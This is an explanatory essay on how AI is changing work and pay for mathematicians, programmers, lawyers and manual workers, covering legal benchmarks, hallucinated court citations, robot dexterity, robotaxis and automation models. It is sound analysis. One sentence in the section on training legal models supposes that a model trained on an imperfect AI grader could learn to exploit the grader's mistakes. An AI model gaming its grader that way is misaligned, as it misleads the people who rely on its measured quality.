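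Established mathematicians can see the same tools very differently from postdocs. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) calls AI "a fantastic tool" at this stage of Baker's career, and has used it to prove new theorems, prepare teaching notes and proofread exams. Someone with a secure post can enjoy the extra theorems, but a postdoc has to compete with others who all have extra theorems too.

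### Why the same progress affects value differently

When coding gets cheaper, a company that sells software can lower its prices, add features or keep the savings, though competition will limit how long it can keep them. How many programmers it then needs depends on the elasticity of demand for software. Employment data can show whether companies are already hiring fewer young developers.

Mathematicians don't sell their theorems, which anyone can use for free. Universities pay most research mathematicians from teaching income, public money and grants, so a department that can fund twenty posts can still fund twenty when AI makes proofs easier to produce. AI instead changes who gets those posts and who still wants them.

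A list of published theorems used to be good evidence of ability, because proving them was hard. It is weaker evidence when some of the proofs may have come from a $200 AI subscription. Hiring committees may then give more weight to talks, teaching or the choice of questions, and a student who spent six years becoming very good at technical proofs could lose out even if the number of posts doesn't fall.

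Competition for a fixed number of academic jobs also explains why people pay for a tool they dislike. A postdoc who uses AI to write twice as many papers has a better chance of getting a job, until the other postdocs do the same. Then they are all paying for a subscription and their chances are back where they started, whereas a software company that doubles its output has more to sell.

Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, worries most about a shortage of mathematicians. Mathematics is a small field, and each generation teaches the next. If many of the best students go elsewhere, universities could have too few experts to understand what AI proves. The shortage would make the remaining experts valuable, but perhaps only after a decade in which the career looked hopeless.

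### What may be left for people

Many people in both fields expect humans to keep choosing the problems and judging the results. In February 2026 Martin Hairer, a Fields Medalist, told the *New York Times* that mathematics was "quite 'safe'", because no language model had come up with a genuinely new idea. A post on the blog Computational Complexity (2026) didn't disagree, but warned that things could change quickly, since a few months earlier its author would have said that AI had never proved a new theorem.

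The best reason to expect judgement to stay scarce is that feedback on it is slow. It can take years to find out whether a research direction was good. According to Newsroom America, models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in METR's tests.

Others expect AI to automate these abilities next. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. People who know a field well have also been too cautious in predicting AI's progress in it. Williams notes that Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and that skilled forecasters had given AI a 10% chance of solving another Millennium problem by the end of 2026.

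Choosing problems well also matters less when many can be attempted at once. A mathematician who needs three years for each serious problem can try perhaps a dozen in a career, so picking the right ones is a valuable skill. A company that can try a thousand problems at once can keep the results of the attempts that succeed. Claude's result of August 2026 came out of a failed attempt at something else, and nobody had to choose it in advance.

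Judging the results is harder to hand over to AI. Somebody still has to decide which of 706 theorems matter, or which of ten versions of an appointment system the dentist's patients will accept. AI can learn this judgement more easily in software, because companies can measure what users click on and pay for. Mathematics has only slower signals, such as whether other researchers build on a result. So people may remain the judges for longer in mathematics, even though AI has gone further with its proofs.

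Even if people keep the work of deciding what to build and judging the results, it may not keep many of them employed. Suppose ten programmers each spend 10% of their time on this work, and AI takes over everything else. One person could then do all the remaining work on their current projects. To keep all ten busy, the firm would need ten times as many projects worth doing. So far, Demirer and colleagues have found 30% more releases.

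## Legal work

Law is a good test of the ideas so far because lawyers work almost entirely with text, which AI handles well, but the results are often hard to check and rules limit who may sell them. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga use drafting a legal brief as an example of work that needs expert thought but no physical action. If text were all that mattered, lawyers would be in much the same position as programmers.

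| Task | How someone can check the result | Where AI stands in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Document review | Reread a random sample | Software has done much of it for years |
| Research | Look up and read every authority | Mostly right, but often incomplete |
| Drafting | Compare with the facts, the law and the client's aims | Speeds up first drafts, which lawyers revise |
| Negotiation | Nobody sees the best terms the other side would have accepted | Can mark up contracts; little evidence on bargaining |
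| Advice | Years later, if ever | Many people without lawyers use it |
| Advocacy | The judge's decision, which also depends on the facts | Writes arguments, but people present them |
| Taking responsibility | The law says who is liable | People and firms only |

### Document review since 2011

In a large lawsuit, lawyers may have to find the relevant documents among millions of emails. Review software usually works like this:

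1. Lawyers label a few thousand documents as relevant or irrelevant.
2. The software learns which words and patterns go with each label, and scores the remaining documents.
3. Lawyers read the documents with the highest scores, and the software learns from their decisions.
4. When few new relevant documents turn up, lawyers read a random sample of the rest to estimate how many they have missed.

The last step in document review, reading a random sample of the unread documents, is an easy way to check the results that most legal work lacks. If 2 documents in a sample of 1,000 are relevant and 900,000 are unread, the lawyers have missed roughly 1,800.

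In March 2011 the *New York Times* reported that such software was replacing teams of lawyers. One software executive told the paper that a single lawyer could now do work that once took 500. In the Truthout column *The Value of an Educated Mind in a High-Tech World*, the economist Paul Krugman called the report "fairly scary" and saw it as a sign that computers might replace educated workers more easily than many manual workers.

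Legal employment grew even as software made each document cheaper to review. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 728,000 lawyers in 2010 and 859,000 in 2023, an 18% increase. Over the same period, the number of paralegals, who do much of the routine document work, rose 43%, from about 256,000 to 366,000. There were far more documents to review, and lawyers had plenty of other tasks. These totals don't show whether the people who relied on review work for their income lost out.

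### Trials with law students

Even in 2023, GPT-4's bar exam score was a poor guide to how much the model would help with legal work. GPT-4 became famous among lawyers that year for passing a simulated bar exam, the test for a US law licence, with a score of about 297, above the pass mark in every jurisdiction that uses that exam. Choi and Schwarcz (2023), in *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis*, gave students GPT-4 during law school exams and found that it helped with simple multiple-choice questions but not with complex essays.

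Researchers then ran randomised trials with more realistic tasks. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, found that GPT-4 made students much faster but improved the quality of their work only slightly and unevenly. The next trial, *AI-Powered Lawyering*, had 127 students (Werner 2025, *Study Shows Legal AI Tools Can Improve Work Quality, Speed*). They did six tasks using Vincent AI (which looks up legal sources before it answers), OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, or no AI. Both tools again made students faster, and they also clearly improved the quality of the work.

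In April 2026 four professors at the University of Minnesota published a trial that also tested what students learn when they use AI. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who commented on a draft, describes the design. About 100 second- and third-year students did four tasks:

1. In up to 75 minutes, they wrote a memo that combined five unfamiliar sources into one legal rule. Only one group could use AI, in this case Gemini 2.5 Pro.
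2. Both groups answered six questions about the rule without AI or notes.
3. Both groups applied the rule to new facts without AI, but with their first memo to hand.
4. Both groups had 20 minutes to revise that second memo with AI.

The students who used AI at the start wrote better first memos in less time and understood the rule at least as well as the others. They also did better on the third task, when nobody could use AI. Daniel Schwarcz, one of the professors, said in Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* that AI had given them a stronger understanding of the law. Another likely reason is that they had better notes, because AI had helped write the memo they were allowed to consult.

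The final revision made many memos slightly worse. AI tended to improve weak work and weaken strong work, so a firm could gain from giving it to a struggling trainee and lose from making its best writer use it in a hurry. The professors also warn that lawyers who rely on AI for years may never learn to work through a hard question themselves, but the experiment was too short to test this.

### How well AI does alone

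The best models have little room left to improve on short legal questions. Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5 first in October, with a score of 88.56% on a large set of legal reasoning tasks. Whole pieces of legal research are much harder for models.

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 413 questions about US law. Fifteen practising lawyers wrote and reviewed the questions, spending about four hours on each. The models could search the web and a database of court decisions. An answer counted as correct only if it met every one of about nine criteria, such as citing a particular statute, and all its sources were genuine.

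The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, got 42.9% of the questions completely right, at about $3 per question. It earned 85.4% of the available points, so the answers that fell short were typically still mostly right. This is a problem for lawyers, who can't tell which answers lack something important without redoing much of the research. Without the search tools, the model got only 8.7% completely right.

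The models' average success rate was 44.2% in health law but 14.9% in family law. Models also did worse on questions that required reconciling several authorities, getting 20.4% right compared with 29.9% of the others. Reconciling authorities is a large part of what clients pay experienced lawyers for. Short tests did not predict these results well. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview ranks fourth on LegalBench but got only 20.8% of the research questions completely right.

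Harvey, a company that sells AI to lawyers, set longer tasks in its Legal Agent Benchmark. For one task, it hid nine legal issues in the documents and wrote 57 criteria for the answer (LawNext, 2026). Harvey gives no partial credit, because a memo that misses two of the ten risks in a deal could still ruin the client. *Harvey Unveils Initial Results of Legal AI Benchmark LAB* (Baruo, 2026) reports that the leading models completed fewer than 10% of the tasks in May 2026.

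That result sounds worse than it is, because a model must meet every criterion to complete a task, and each task has roughly 62 (about 75,000 criteria across 1,200 tasks). A model that met each criterion 96% of the time, with its errors spread at random, would complete only 8% of the tasks. Few human first drafts would pass either, which is why senior lawyers review them. Both tests also predate the strongest models of late 2026, which probably score higher.

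There is much less evidence on the other tasks. *Harvey Expands Legal Agent Benchmark to Contract Negotiation* (Pinkston, 2026) reports that in June Harvey added 500 tasks on drafting, reviewing and negotiating contracts. But the negotiation tasks involve responding to the other side's changes on paper, which is only part of negotiating. Drozdov and colleagues left out strategy, negotiation and advising clients because those tasks have no single correct answer.

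### Invented citations

Language models sometimes *hallucinate*, or produce false statements that look real. In law, the best-known example is a citation to a case that does not exist. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a worldwide database of court decisions that deal with hallucinated material. It had 2,334 cases by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people without a lawyer (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

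| Period in 2026 | Cases in the database |
|---|---|
| First quarter | 462 |
| Second quarter | 435 |
| Third quarter | 376 |
| Fourth quarter, to 23 November | 117 |

Charlotin credits better AI for most of the decline, but some of it may disappear as earlier cases are added to the database. OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) gave Charlotin's total in early April 2026 as "more than 1,200", and the database now has about 1,400 cases from before that month. The record for lawyers alone also looks worse than the quarterly trend suggests. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), which uses the same database, counts 14 US decisions involving a lawyer in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to 10 October.

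Journalists found at least 25 cases in England and Wales this year with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). In one, a barrister in a $21 million dispute between two oil companies relied on a ruling that AI had made up. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) lists 100 cases across the UK, including suspected ones.

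These numbers are tiny compared with the millions of cases that courts handle each year, and Charlotin doesn't consider invented citations a major problem. The numbers are better evidence about how lawyers check their work than about AI, because anyone can find out in a minute whether a case exists, but some lawyers didn't check. One reason may be that a false citation also wastes the opponent's and the judge's time, which doesn't hurt the lawyer who filed it unless a court imposes a penalty.

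More serious errors take longer to find. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* distinguishes invented cases from real ones cited with the wrong name, the wrong page or an altered quotation. Software can catch many of these errors. But someone has to read a case to know whether it supports the argument, so a brief with 30 citations might take half an hour to check for invented cases and a full day to check properly. A lawyer has to repeat the research to find out whether the brief missed an important case. As AI stops inventing cases, the remaining errors will mostly be the ones that take longer to find.

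### Licences, liability and the billable hour

Most US states ban the unauthorised practice of law, which usually includes advising someone on their own legal problem without a licence. A company can sell AI to lawyers, or offer general legal information, but it takes a risk if it sells a program as a replacement for a lawyer. England requires authorisation only for certain activities, such as conducting a lawsuit or speaking for a client in court, and not for ordinary legal advice.

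In 2025 the regulator of solicitors in England and Wales authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to recover small unpaid debts. Its solicitors remain responsible for the work, and the regulator said the system would not be able to suggest case law because the risk of error was too high. So licensing rules don't necessarily keep AI out of a profession. As with the court reporters mentioned earlier, a few solicitors could sign off work that used to need many.

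By Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga's ratings, professional standards keep AI out of 11.5% of working time across the whole US economy, and statutes keep it out of 8.0%. A profession can change its standards without waiting for a legislature, but its members may not want to if the standards protect their income.

Liability gives lawyers a reason to keep checking AI's work. OPB reports that a US federal court ordered a lawyer in Oregon to pay $109,700 in penalties and costs over AI errors. At least one US state has also changed its court rules to require filings to include verification that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). A client can sue a lawyer or complain to the regulator, so part of the fee pays for having someone to hold responsible.

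Billing by the hour weakens the incentive to save time. Suppose a lawyer charges $400 an hour and AI cuts the work on a contract from ten hours to four. The bill falls from $4,000 to $1,600, and the firm loses $2,400 unless it can fill the other six hours with billable work. If the firm charges a fixed $4,000, it keeps the saving until a competitor offers a lower price. A company's own legal department doesn't bill for its time, so it has good reason to adopt AI early and send less work to outside firms.

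### Cheaper claims and busier courts

Cheaper legal work can create more disputes. If someone has a 50% chance of winning $3,000, the claim is worth $1,500 on average. Paying a lawyer $5,000 to pursue it would lose money on average, but spending $500 on court fees and an AI subscription would not. The other side then has to respond, perhaps also with AI. Since September 2026, OpenAI has offered law firms a version of its GPT-6 Astra model set up for legal work (*Introducing Astra for Law*, 2026). When both sides can buy the same model, each may use it to write more without gaining an advantage.

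The best evidence of extra litigation comes from US federal court cases in which people represent themselves. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) covers more than 4.5 million civil cases not brought by prisoners. The share with a self-represented party had been about 11% for two decades, but it reached 16.8% in the 2025 financial year. The increase came in cases that depend on a well-organised account of the facts, such as civil rights and consumer credit. There was almost none in patent or securities cases, which need sustained expertise.

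These cases also generate more work for the courts. By mid-2025, they were adding 158% more documents and other entries to court files in their first 180 days than the pre-AI average. The cases did not finish sooner, and only Congress can add federal judges, so judges' time may become the bottleneck.

Shah and Levy don't claim to have proved that AI caused the increase, because everyone got access to AI at once. But they ran an AI detector on 1,600 complaints (the documents that start a lawsuit) and found AI-generated text in 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that detectors often flag text by non-native English speakers and miss paraphrased AI text. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* found that one detector flagged between 10% and 98% of the same complaints, depending on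 its settings. After calibrating their method on filings with known hallucinations, the Stanford researchers still found signs of AI in more than a third of the 2026 complaints they examined from Santa Clara County, California. These findings make it fairly certain that AI drafting has grown, but its exact level is still uncertain.

AI probably had little to do with the rise in civil cases in US state courts from 11.3 million in 2022 to 12.5 million in 2023. Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts* reports the rise and mentions AI as a possible cause. But if only about 1% of state complaints contained AI text in 2023, as in Shah and Levy's federal sample, AI can't explain most of an 11% increase.

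As more people use AI to sue without a lawyer, defence lawyers may gain work, because the companies being sued usually hire one. Lawyers who used to write simple claims may lose work.

### Whether AI can learn to argue

AI got good at mathematics partly by practising against a reliable checker. "AI as Normal Technology" suggests that AI may never get as good at legal reasoning, because it cannot write millions of legal arguments and immediately find out which are good.

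AI models can now provide part of that feedback. Drozdov and colleagues had three lawyers and several AI models grade the same answers against written criteria. GPT-5.4 agreed with the majority of the lawyers 87.4% of the time, compared with 83.4% for individual lawyers. An AI grader can therefore judge whether an answer meets a lawyer's criteria about as well as another lawyer can, and it can do so thousands of times a day.

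Training with such feedback appears to work. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how the legal publisher Thomson Reuters retrained a freely available Chinese model, partly by rewarding it for citing accurately and using sources faithfully. The model's average score on the company's legal tests rose from 73.3% to 78.4%, level with Claude Opus 4.8, and its legal reasoning score rose from 66.5% to 73.2%. The final training run cost less than $450,000. Thomson Reuters chose the tests and sells legal software, so independent results would be more convincing, but the gains are hard to reconcile with a strict version of Narayanan's argument.

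The feedback still takes a lot of lawyers' time to create, and it is imperfect. At four hours a question, 200 lawyers would need about a year to write 100,000 questions with grading criteria. GPT-5.4 also wrongly passed 5.6% of the criteria it graded, and a model trained on its grades could learn to exploit those mistakes.

Persuading a judge is harder for an AI model to practise than finding the law. Eric Posner, a law professor, compared AI "judges" with human ones and found that the AI models applied the rules with complete consistency. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that Posner thinks this may be a weakness, because human judges also draw on experience and social context. A model that practised on an AI judge might therefore learn arguments that would lose before a human one. So Narayanan's argument is strongest for advocacy and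 for advice where the law is uncertain, and weakest for research, which is a large part of junior lawyers' work.

### Junior lawyers, pay and fees

AI is reaching junior legal tasks first. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (students who work at a law firm before it decides whether to hire them) said they used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. If firms needed fewer juniors as a result, automation would be starting at the bottom of the profession.

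Hiring figures up to 2024 don't show a fall in demand for new lawyers. About 93% of US law graduates from the class of 2024 had a job ten months later, a record. The standard first-year salary at the largest firms rose from $160,000 in 2011 to $225,000 by the end of 2023, a rise of about 4% after inflation. Large firms also raised their hourly rates by around 6% a year in 2023 and 2024, well above inflation, so clients weren't yet paying less per hour.

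But these figures are too old to settle the question. Large US firms choose most of their new lawyers about two years before the lawyers start work, so many of the 2024 graduates were picked before ChatGPT existed. A firm that decided in 2026 to halve its intake would still have a normal class of new lawyers in 2027. The cut would appear much sooner in the number of summer places firms offer than in the number of lawyers they employ, so the number of summer places is the better figure for a student deciding whether to study law to check first.

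## Manual and other physical work

A student put off law by that uncertainty might consider a trade, since robots are still worse than people at most manual work. McKinsey Global Institute's *Agents, robots, and us* estimates that physical work takes up about 35% of US working hours. Technology that companies or laboratories had demonstrated by late 2025 could, in theory, do a little over a third of that work (13 of the 35 percentage points) and about two-thirds of nonphysical work (44 of the other 65).

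### What makes a physical job hard for a robot

A physical job is harder to automate if it needs nimble hands, if the setting keeps changing, if errors have serious consequences, or if customers want or the law requires a person there. The table gives rough ratings.

| Job | Dexterity | Variety of setting | Cost of an error | Need for a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory assembly | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
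| Warehouse picking | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Driving a taxi | Low | High | Very high | Low |
| Cleaning hotel rooms | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Plumbing | High | High | Medium | Low |
| Nursing | High | High | Very high | High |
| Surgery | Very high | Medium | Very high | Medium |

A driver only has to steer, accelerate and brake, which is one reason driverless taxis arrived before robot cleaners, even though a driving error can kill. Plumbers and surgeons both need dexterity, but a surgeon works in a prepared room on a patient who lies still, while a plumber may find forty-year-old pipes behind a kitchen cupboard. The plumber, however, can usually fix a mistake.

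Companies can also change the workplace to suit the machine. Rodney Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, describes how soft shipping packages and the suction cups that pick them up developed together, so many warehouse robots don't need fingers. But customers are unlikely to rebuild their kitchens so that a robot can do the plumbing.

Robots' clumsiness does less to protect teachers and pharmacists, Erdil's examples of people who work in person but don't need much dexterity. Software can check a prescription for dangerous drug combinations and a machine can count the tablets, so a pharmacist's job depends more on the law and on customers who want to talk to a person.

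Other jobs have a physical setting but involve relatively little manual work. Power plant operators and railroad conductors, who mostly monitor and control equipment, scored high on Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's index, as did supervisors of aircraft cargo handling. Someone at a power plant still has to free a stuck valve by hand, but that may not take a full crew on every shift. Someone who wants a job that is hard to automate can therefore look at how much of the work is manual.

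### How robots learn to move

Traditional factory robots repeat programmed movements, which works well when every part arrives in the same place. Newer robots often use a *vision-language-action model*, which turns camera images and an instruction, such as "put the brackets in the tray", into movements of the arms and hands.

Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes how the company and its customers train such a model for a new task:

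1. People demonstrate the task, often by controlling the robot's arms remotely.
2. Developers train the model to make similar movements when it sees similar images.
3. They test it on the real robot.
4. They look at what went wrong, such as a shirt that was inside out, and use the failures to decide what to demonstrate next.

This can be quick for a narrow task. After four days of such work, a company called Almond had a robot smoothing the rough edges of parts for its own assembly.

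The demonstrations are slow to collect because each one takes as long as the task itself. Brooks quotes the roboticist Benjie Holson as saying that people typically record an activity of 10 to 30 seconds hundreds of times. Three hundred recordings of 20 seconds make only 100 minutes of data, and somebody has to put the objects back each time. Language models could learn from text that people had already written for other reasons, but there is no comparable archive of robot movements. Recordings from one robot also may not suit another with different arms.

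Companies are trying several ways around the shortage of robot data. Google DeepMind used its Gemini 4 Argon model to build virtual copies of real scenes and generate thousands of variations for practice, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). Runway's *Praxis-1* is a robot-control model trained first on video, which is much more plentiful. Skills can also carry over between machines. A Physical Intelligence model folded clothes with a pair of industrial arms after learning to fold only on much smaller ones, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026).

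These methods help most with movements a camera can follow, because video shows where the fingers go but not how hard they press.

### The argument about touch

Brooks, who has built robots for decades, thinks this lack of touch data is the main obstacle. AI learned to recognise speech, label pictures and write text from huge numbers of examples. Engineers could use existing formats for storing and sending sound, images and words, but nobody has developed a comparable way to record what a hand feels and play it back.

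A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. In an experiment Brooks describes, a woman took seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled, dropped matches, and took about four times as long, although she could still see as well.

Holson estimates that robots trained from demonstrations are accurate to within 1 to 3 centimetres, which is enough to fold a towel but not to start a small screw. In September 2025 Brooks concluded that the first profitable use of humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Scientific American contrasts this with the view of Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who had called the gap "a few-years-away problem" that March. Both men have a commercial interest, since Nvidia supplies robot developers and Brooks's company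 makes warehouse robots on wheels.

Results from November 2026 support Huang more than Brooks on the pace of progress. Google DeepMind tested its new model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, on more than 200 tasks. The table shows success rates reported by 智东西.

| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Closing a toolbox lid | 0% | 93% |
| Untying a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% |
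| Hanging up a cardigan | 0% | 62% |
| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |
| Folding trousers | 0% | 40% |

Some of these tasks need fairly fine control, so Brooks was probably too pessimistic about what robots could learn in a year. But the forecast was about profitable use, and a robot that fails to fold trousers 60% of the time needs someone standing next to it. Results on other tests are also modest. The best model on RoboDojo, a set of simulated robot tasks, had a success score of 36.05, according to 环球网's *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* (2026).

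Google DeepMind also tried its model in two Mercedes-Benz factories, one in Hungary and one in Germany. Apptronik's humanoid robot, Apollo 2, took loose metal brackets out of bins and placed them in trays for the production line. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes the trial as a proof of concept.

If the 96% applies to each bracket and a tray holds ten, about a third of the trays would contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.96¹⁰ = 0.34). A worker or a camera could find most of these mistakes quickly, so the robot might still be useful. But 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that Google hasn't disclosed how long the trial lasted, how many attempts the robot made or how fast the line ran. Metal brackets are also rigid and hard to damage, so the trial is a weak test of touch.

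### From a working demonstration to wide use

Self-driving cars are the best evidence of how long a machine can take to spread once it works. In October 2015, one of Google's self-driving cars took Steve Mahan, who is blind, through Austin, Texas, with nobody else in the car. The project became Waymo, which did not open a driverless taxi service to the general public until 2020, in Phoenix.

Waymo served the public in 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, or about 357,000 a week, according to state regulator data reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). The service took about eleven years to grow from one passenger in Austin to common use in some cities, and most US cities still don't have it.

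Robotaxis are now spreading much faster. In October, Waymo was adding nearly 250 square miles to its service areas in a single week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). It had roughly 4,000 cars that month and reportedly planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, which would mean doubling the fleet about every six months (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). A taxi driver in 2020 who judged the threat by the previous five years would have seen almost no change.

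Even 20,000 driverless cars would replace only a small share of the millions of Americans who drive for a living. If each car did the work of three people because it can run day and night, the fleet would do the work of 60,000.

A self-driving car can drive well and still be expensive to run as a taxi. Hubbard reports that nearly half of the miles Waymo's cars drive in California carry no passenger. If a car costs $1 a mile to run, each mile with a passenger costs almost $2. Taxis with human drivers also travel empty some of the time, but Waymo also pays for costly sensors and for people who assist the cars remotely.

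Other physical jobs could take longer than eleven years to automate, or less. A robot that folds towels can fail without hurting anyone, so it doesn't need the years of safety testing that driverless cars did. But controlling a hand is much harder than steering, and robot makers have less data than car companies.

### Robots in paid use, and what they cost

Factories use far more robots than taxi companies do. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use worldwide in 2024, including 542,000 installed that year. Most are arms fixed in one place that weld, paint or move parts, and they took decades to spread.

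AI is extending automation to vehicles and to places that change more. Physical Intelligence shows a wheel loader with nobody in the cab scooping up material and tipping it into a truck at a commercial site in Utah. Operating a loader is closer to driving than to plumbing, because the machine already has a bucket and doesn't need fingers. McKinsey rates drivers and machine operators as the physical workers whose jobs robots could come closest to taking over completely.

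Humanoid robots are mostly still in trials, but Agility's Digit has moved crates for a paying customer in a Georgia warehouse since 2024. AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI* reports a newer 18-month contract to test Digit in aircraft inspections for the US Air Force.

Walking robots can also fall on people. Brooks advises staying at least 3 metres from a full-size one, which would rule out nursing. Google DeepMind reports that a new safety method raised its model's rate of safely completing tasks near people by 43%, but that could mean a rise from 60% to 86% or from 20% to 29%.

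The price of a robot is only part of what its work costs. Suppose a humanoid costs $60,000, lasts three years, and needs $10,000 a year for repairs and electricity. If it works 4,000 hours a year, that comes to $7.50 an hour. One person on $25 an hour looks after five robots, which adds $5. If the robot works half as fast as a person, replacing an hour of human work costs:

cost = ($7.50 + $5) ÷ 0.5 = $25

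The robot then costs the same as a worker on $25 an hour. Halving its purchase price would cut that to $20, but doubling its speed would cut it to $12.50. So the robot's speed in the Mercedes trial, which was not disclosed, matters at least as much to a factory manager as its price.

Low wages can also delay automation. According to McKinsey, the jobs robots are closest to being able to take over pay an average of about $42,000 a year, or roughly $21 an hour. At that wage, employing a person would be cheaper than using the robot in the example.

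### A growth model with an 80-year gap

Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, estimates how long physical work might lag behind cognitive work. The starting point is a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo, in which computers can do any work if they have enough computing power. Bara adds Moravec's paradox by assuming that physical tasks need far more computation. The amount of each kind of work that gets done is:

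work done = human hours + (computation used ÷ α)

Here α is the computation needed to replace one hour of human work. If people supply L hours a year, computers can replace all of them once the yearly supply of computation reaches α × L. The supply starts at Q and grows by about 22% a year, so the wait is:

years = ln(α × L ÷ Q) ÷ 0.2

Bara's example sets L at 10⁹ hours and Q at 10²² operations a year. The two kinds of work differ only in α.

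| | Cognitive work | Physical work |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per human hour (α) | 10¹⁴ | 10²¹ |
| Operations needed per year (α × L) | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
| Growth needed in computing supply | 10 times | 100 million times |
| Years until full automation | 11.5 | 92 |

The example treats both kinds of work as equally important. Workers receive all the income at first, half of it once computers do the cognitive work, and none once computers also do the physical work. If computers could never do some essential physical task, workers would keep half the income permanently.

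The gap of about 80 years comes entirely from assuming that an hour of physical work needs ten million times as much computation. Each tenfold cut in that requirement brings the automation of physical work forward by 11.5 years.

| Cut in the physical requirement | Years until physical automation | Gap after cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 81 years |
| A thousandfold | 58 | 46 years |
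| A millionfold | 23 | 11.5 years |
| Ten-millionfold | 11.5 | None |

A thousandfold cut to Bara's figure for physical work is easy to justify. The figure amounts to about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, roughly 30 to 3,000 times Erdil's estimate of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ for the whole human brain. Bara cites Erdil's article for a higher range for robots, but the article contains only the brain estimate.

The starting supply of computation is also inconsistent. Bara's introduction puts the world's AI computing capacity at about 10²² operations a second, but the example uses 10²² a year, which is about 32 million times less. With the larger supply, computers could do all the cognitive work from the start and all the physical work after about six years.

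The estimate also assumes a billion hours of work, which is only what about 500,000 full-time employees do. With 160 million employees, roughly the US workforce, physical automation would take about 29 years longer. Correcting both figures gives about 35 years for physical work, still assuming Bara's high computing requirement and growth in computing that is slow by recent standards.

The model also leaves out data and robotic hands, which seem to limit robots more than computing power does. AIAIAI.FYI reports that Multiverse Computing has shrunk a robot-control model enough to run on a small computer with 8 GB of memory. The smaller version scored only 30.8% on one set of tests, but the larger original scored 20.5%. A student choosing between plumbing and accounting can learn from Bara that the lag might be long, but shouldn't rely on the 92-year figure.

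### When AI directs human hands

AI might tell someone who isn't a plumber how to do a plumber's work long before robots can do it. McKinsey imagines a solar farm where software predicts which parts will fail and gives a human technician a list of repairs in order of priority. A drone looks for faults, and a wheeled robot cleans the panels and does minor repairs. The technician checks the diagnoses and handles the difficult repairs.

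The technician in that example still needs training, but AI could also guide someone with very little. Suppose a worker looks at a broken boiler while wearing glasses with a camera. The AI system identifies the faulty pump, explains which valve to close first, and checks each step. A plumber's training covers both diagnosis and repair, and AI would supply much of the diagnosis. After a few months' training, the worker might do repairs that used to need a qualified plumber.

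This could increase demand for manual workers without specialist training, because they would take over some of the specialists' work and because cheaper repairs would lead people to fix things they now replace or ignore. Qualified plumbers would face more competition for simple jobs, though they might also get work correcting other people's mistakes.

Something similar has already happened to London's black-cab drivers, who must memorise about 25,000 streets, usually over three or four years. Satellite navigation gave ordinary drivers directions for almost nothing, so companies such as Uber could recruit people who had never memorised them. The black-cab drivers' knowledge became less valuable while the number of people driving passengers grew.

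AI guidance helps less when a job depends on manual skill. An untrained worker can follow a spoken instruction to tighten a fitting but still not know how it feels just before the thread strips. Guidance would therefore open up jobs like swapping a pump to untrained workers before jobs like soldering a pipe in a cramped space. Even if the guidance were good enough, rules on gas and electrical work could keep them out.

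Guided work may not last, because it could help train the robots that replace the workers. Brooks cites reports that Tesla has workers wear cameras while they fold shirts and pick up objects, so its humanoid robot can learn from the video. A repair company that gave its workers camera glasses would collect similar recordings in thousands of real homes, along with the AI system's instructions for each step.

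## What happens to the pay for the tasks that remain

Camera glasses that diagnosed a broken boiler would take over the hard part of a plumber's job, and pay for the easy part that remains could fall. Software that fills in time sheets takes over an easy part of a solicitor's job, and pay for the harder work that remains could rise. The change in pay depends on how many other people can do the remaining work and how much more customers buy when the price of the service falls.

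### A service with two tasks

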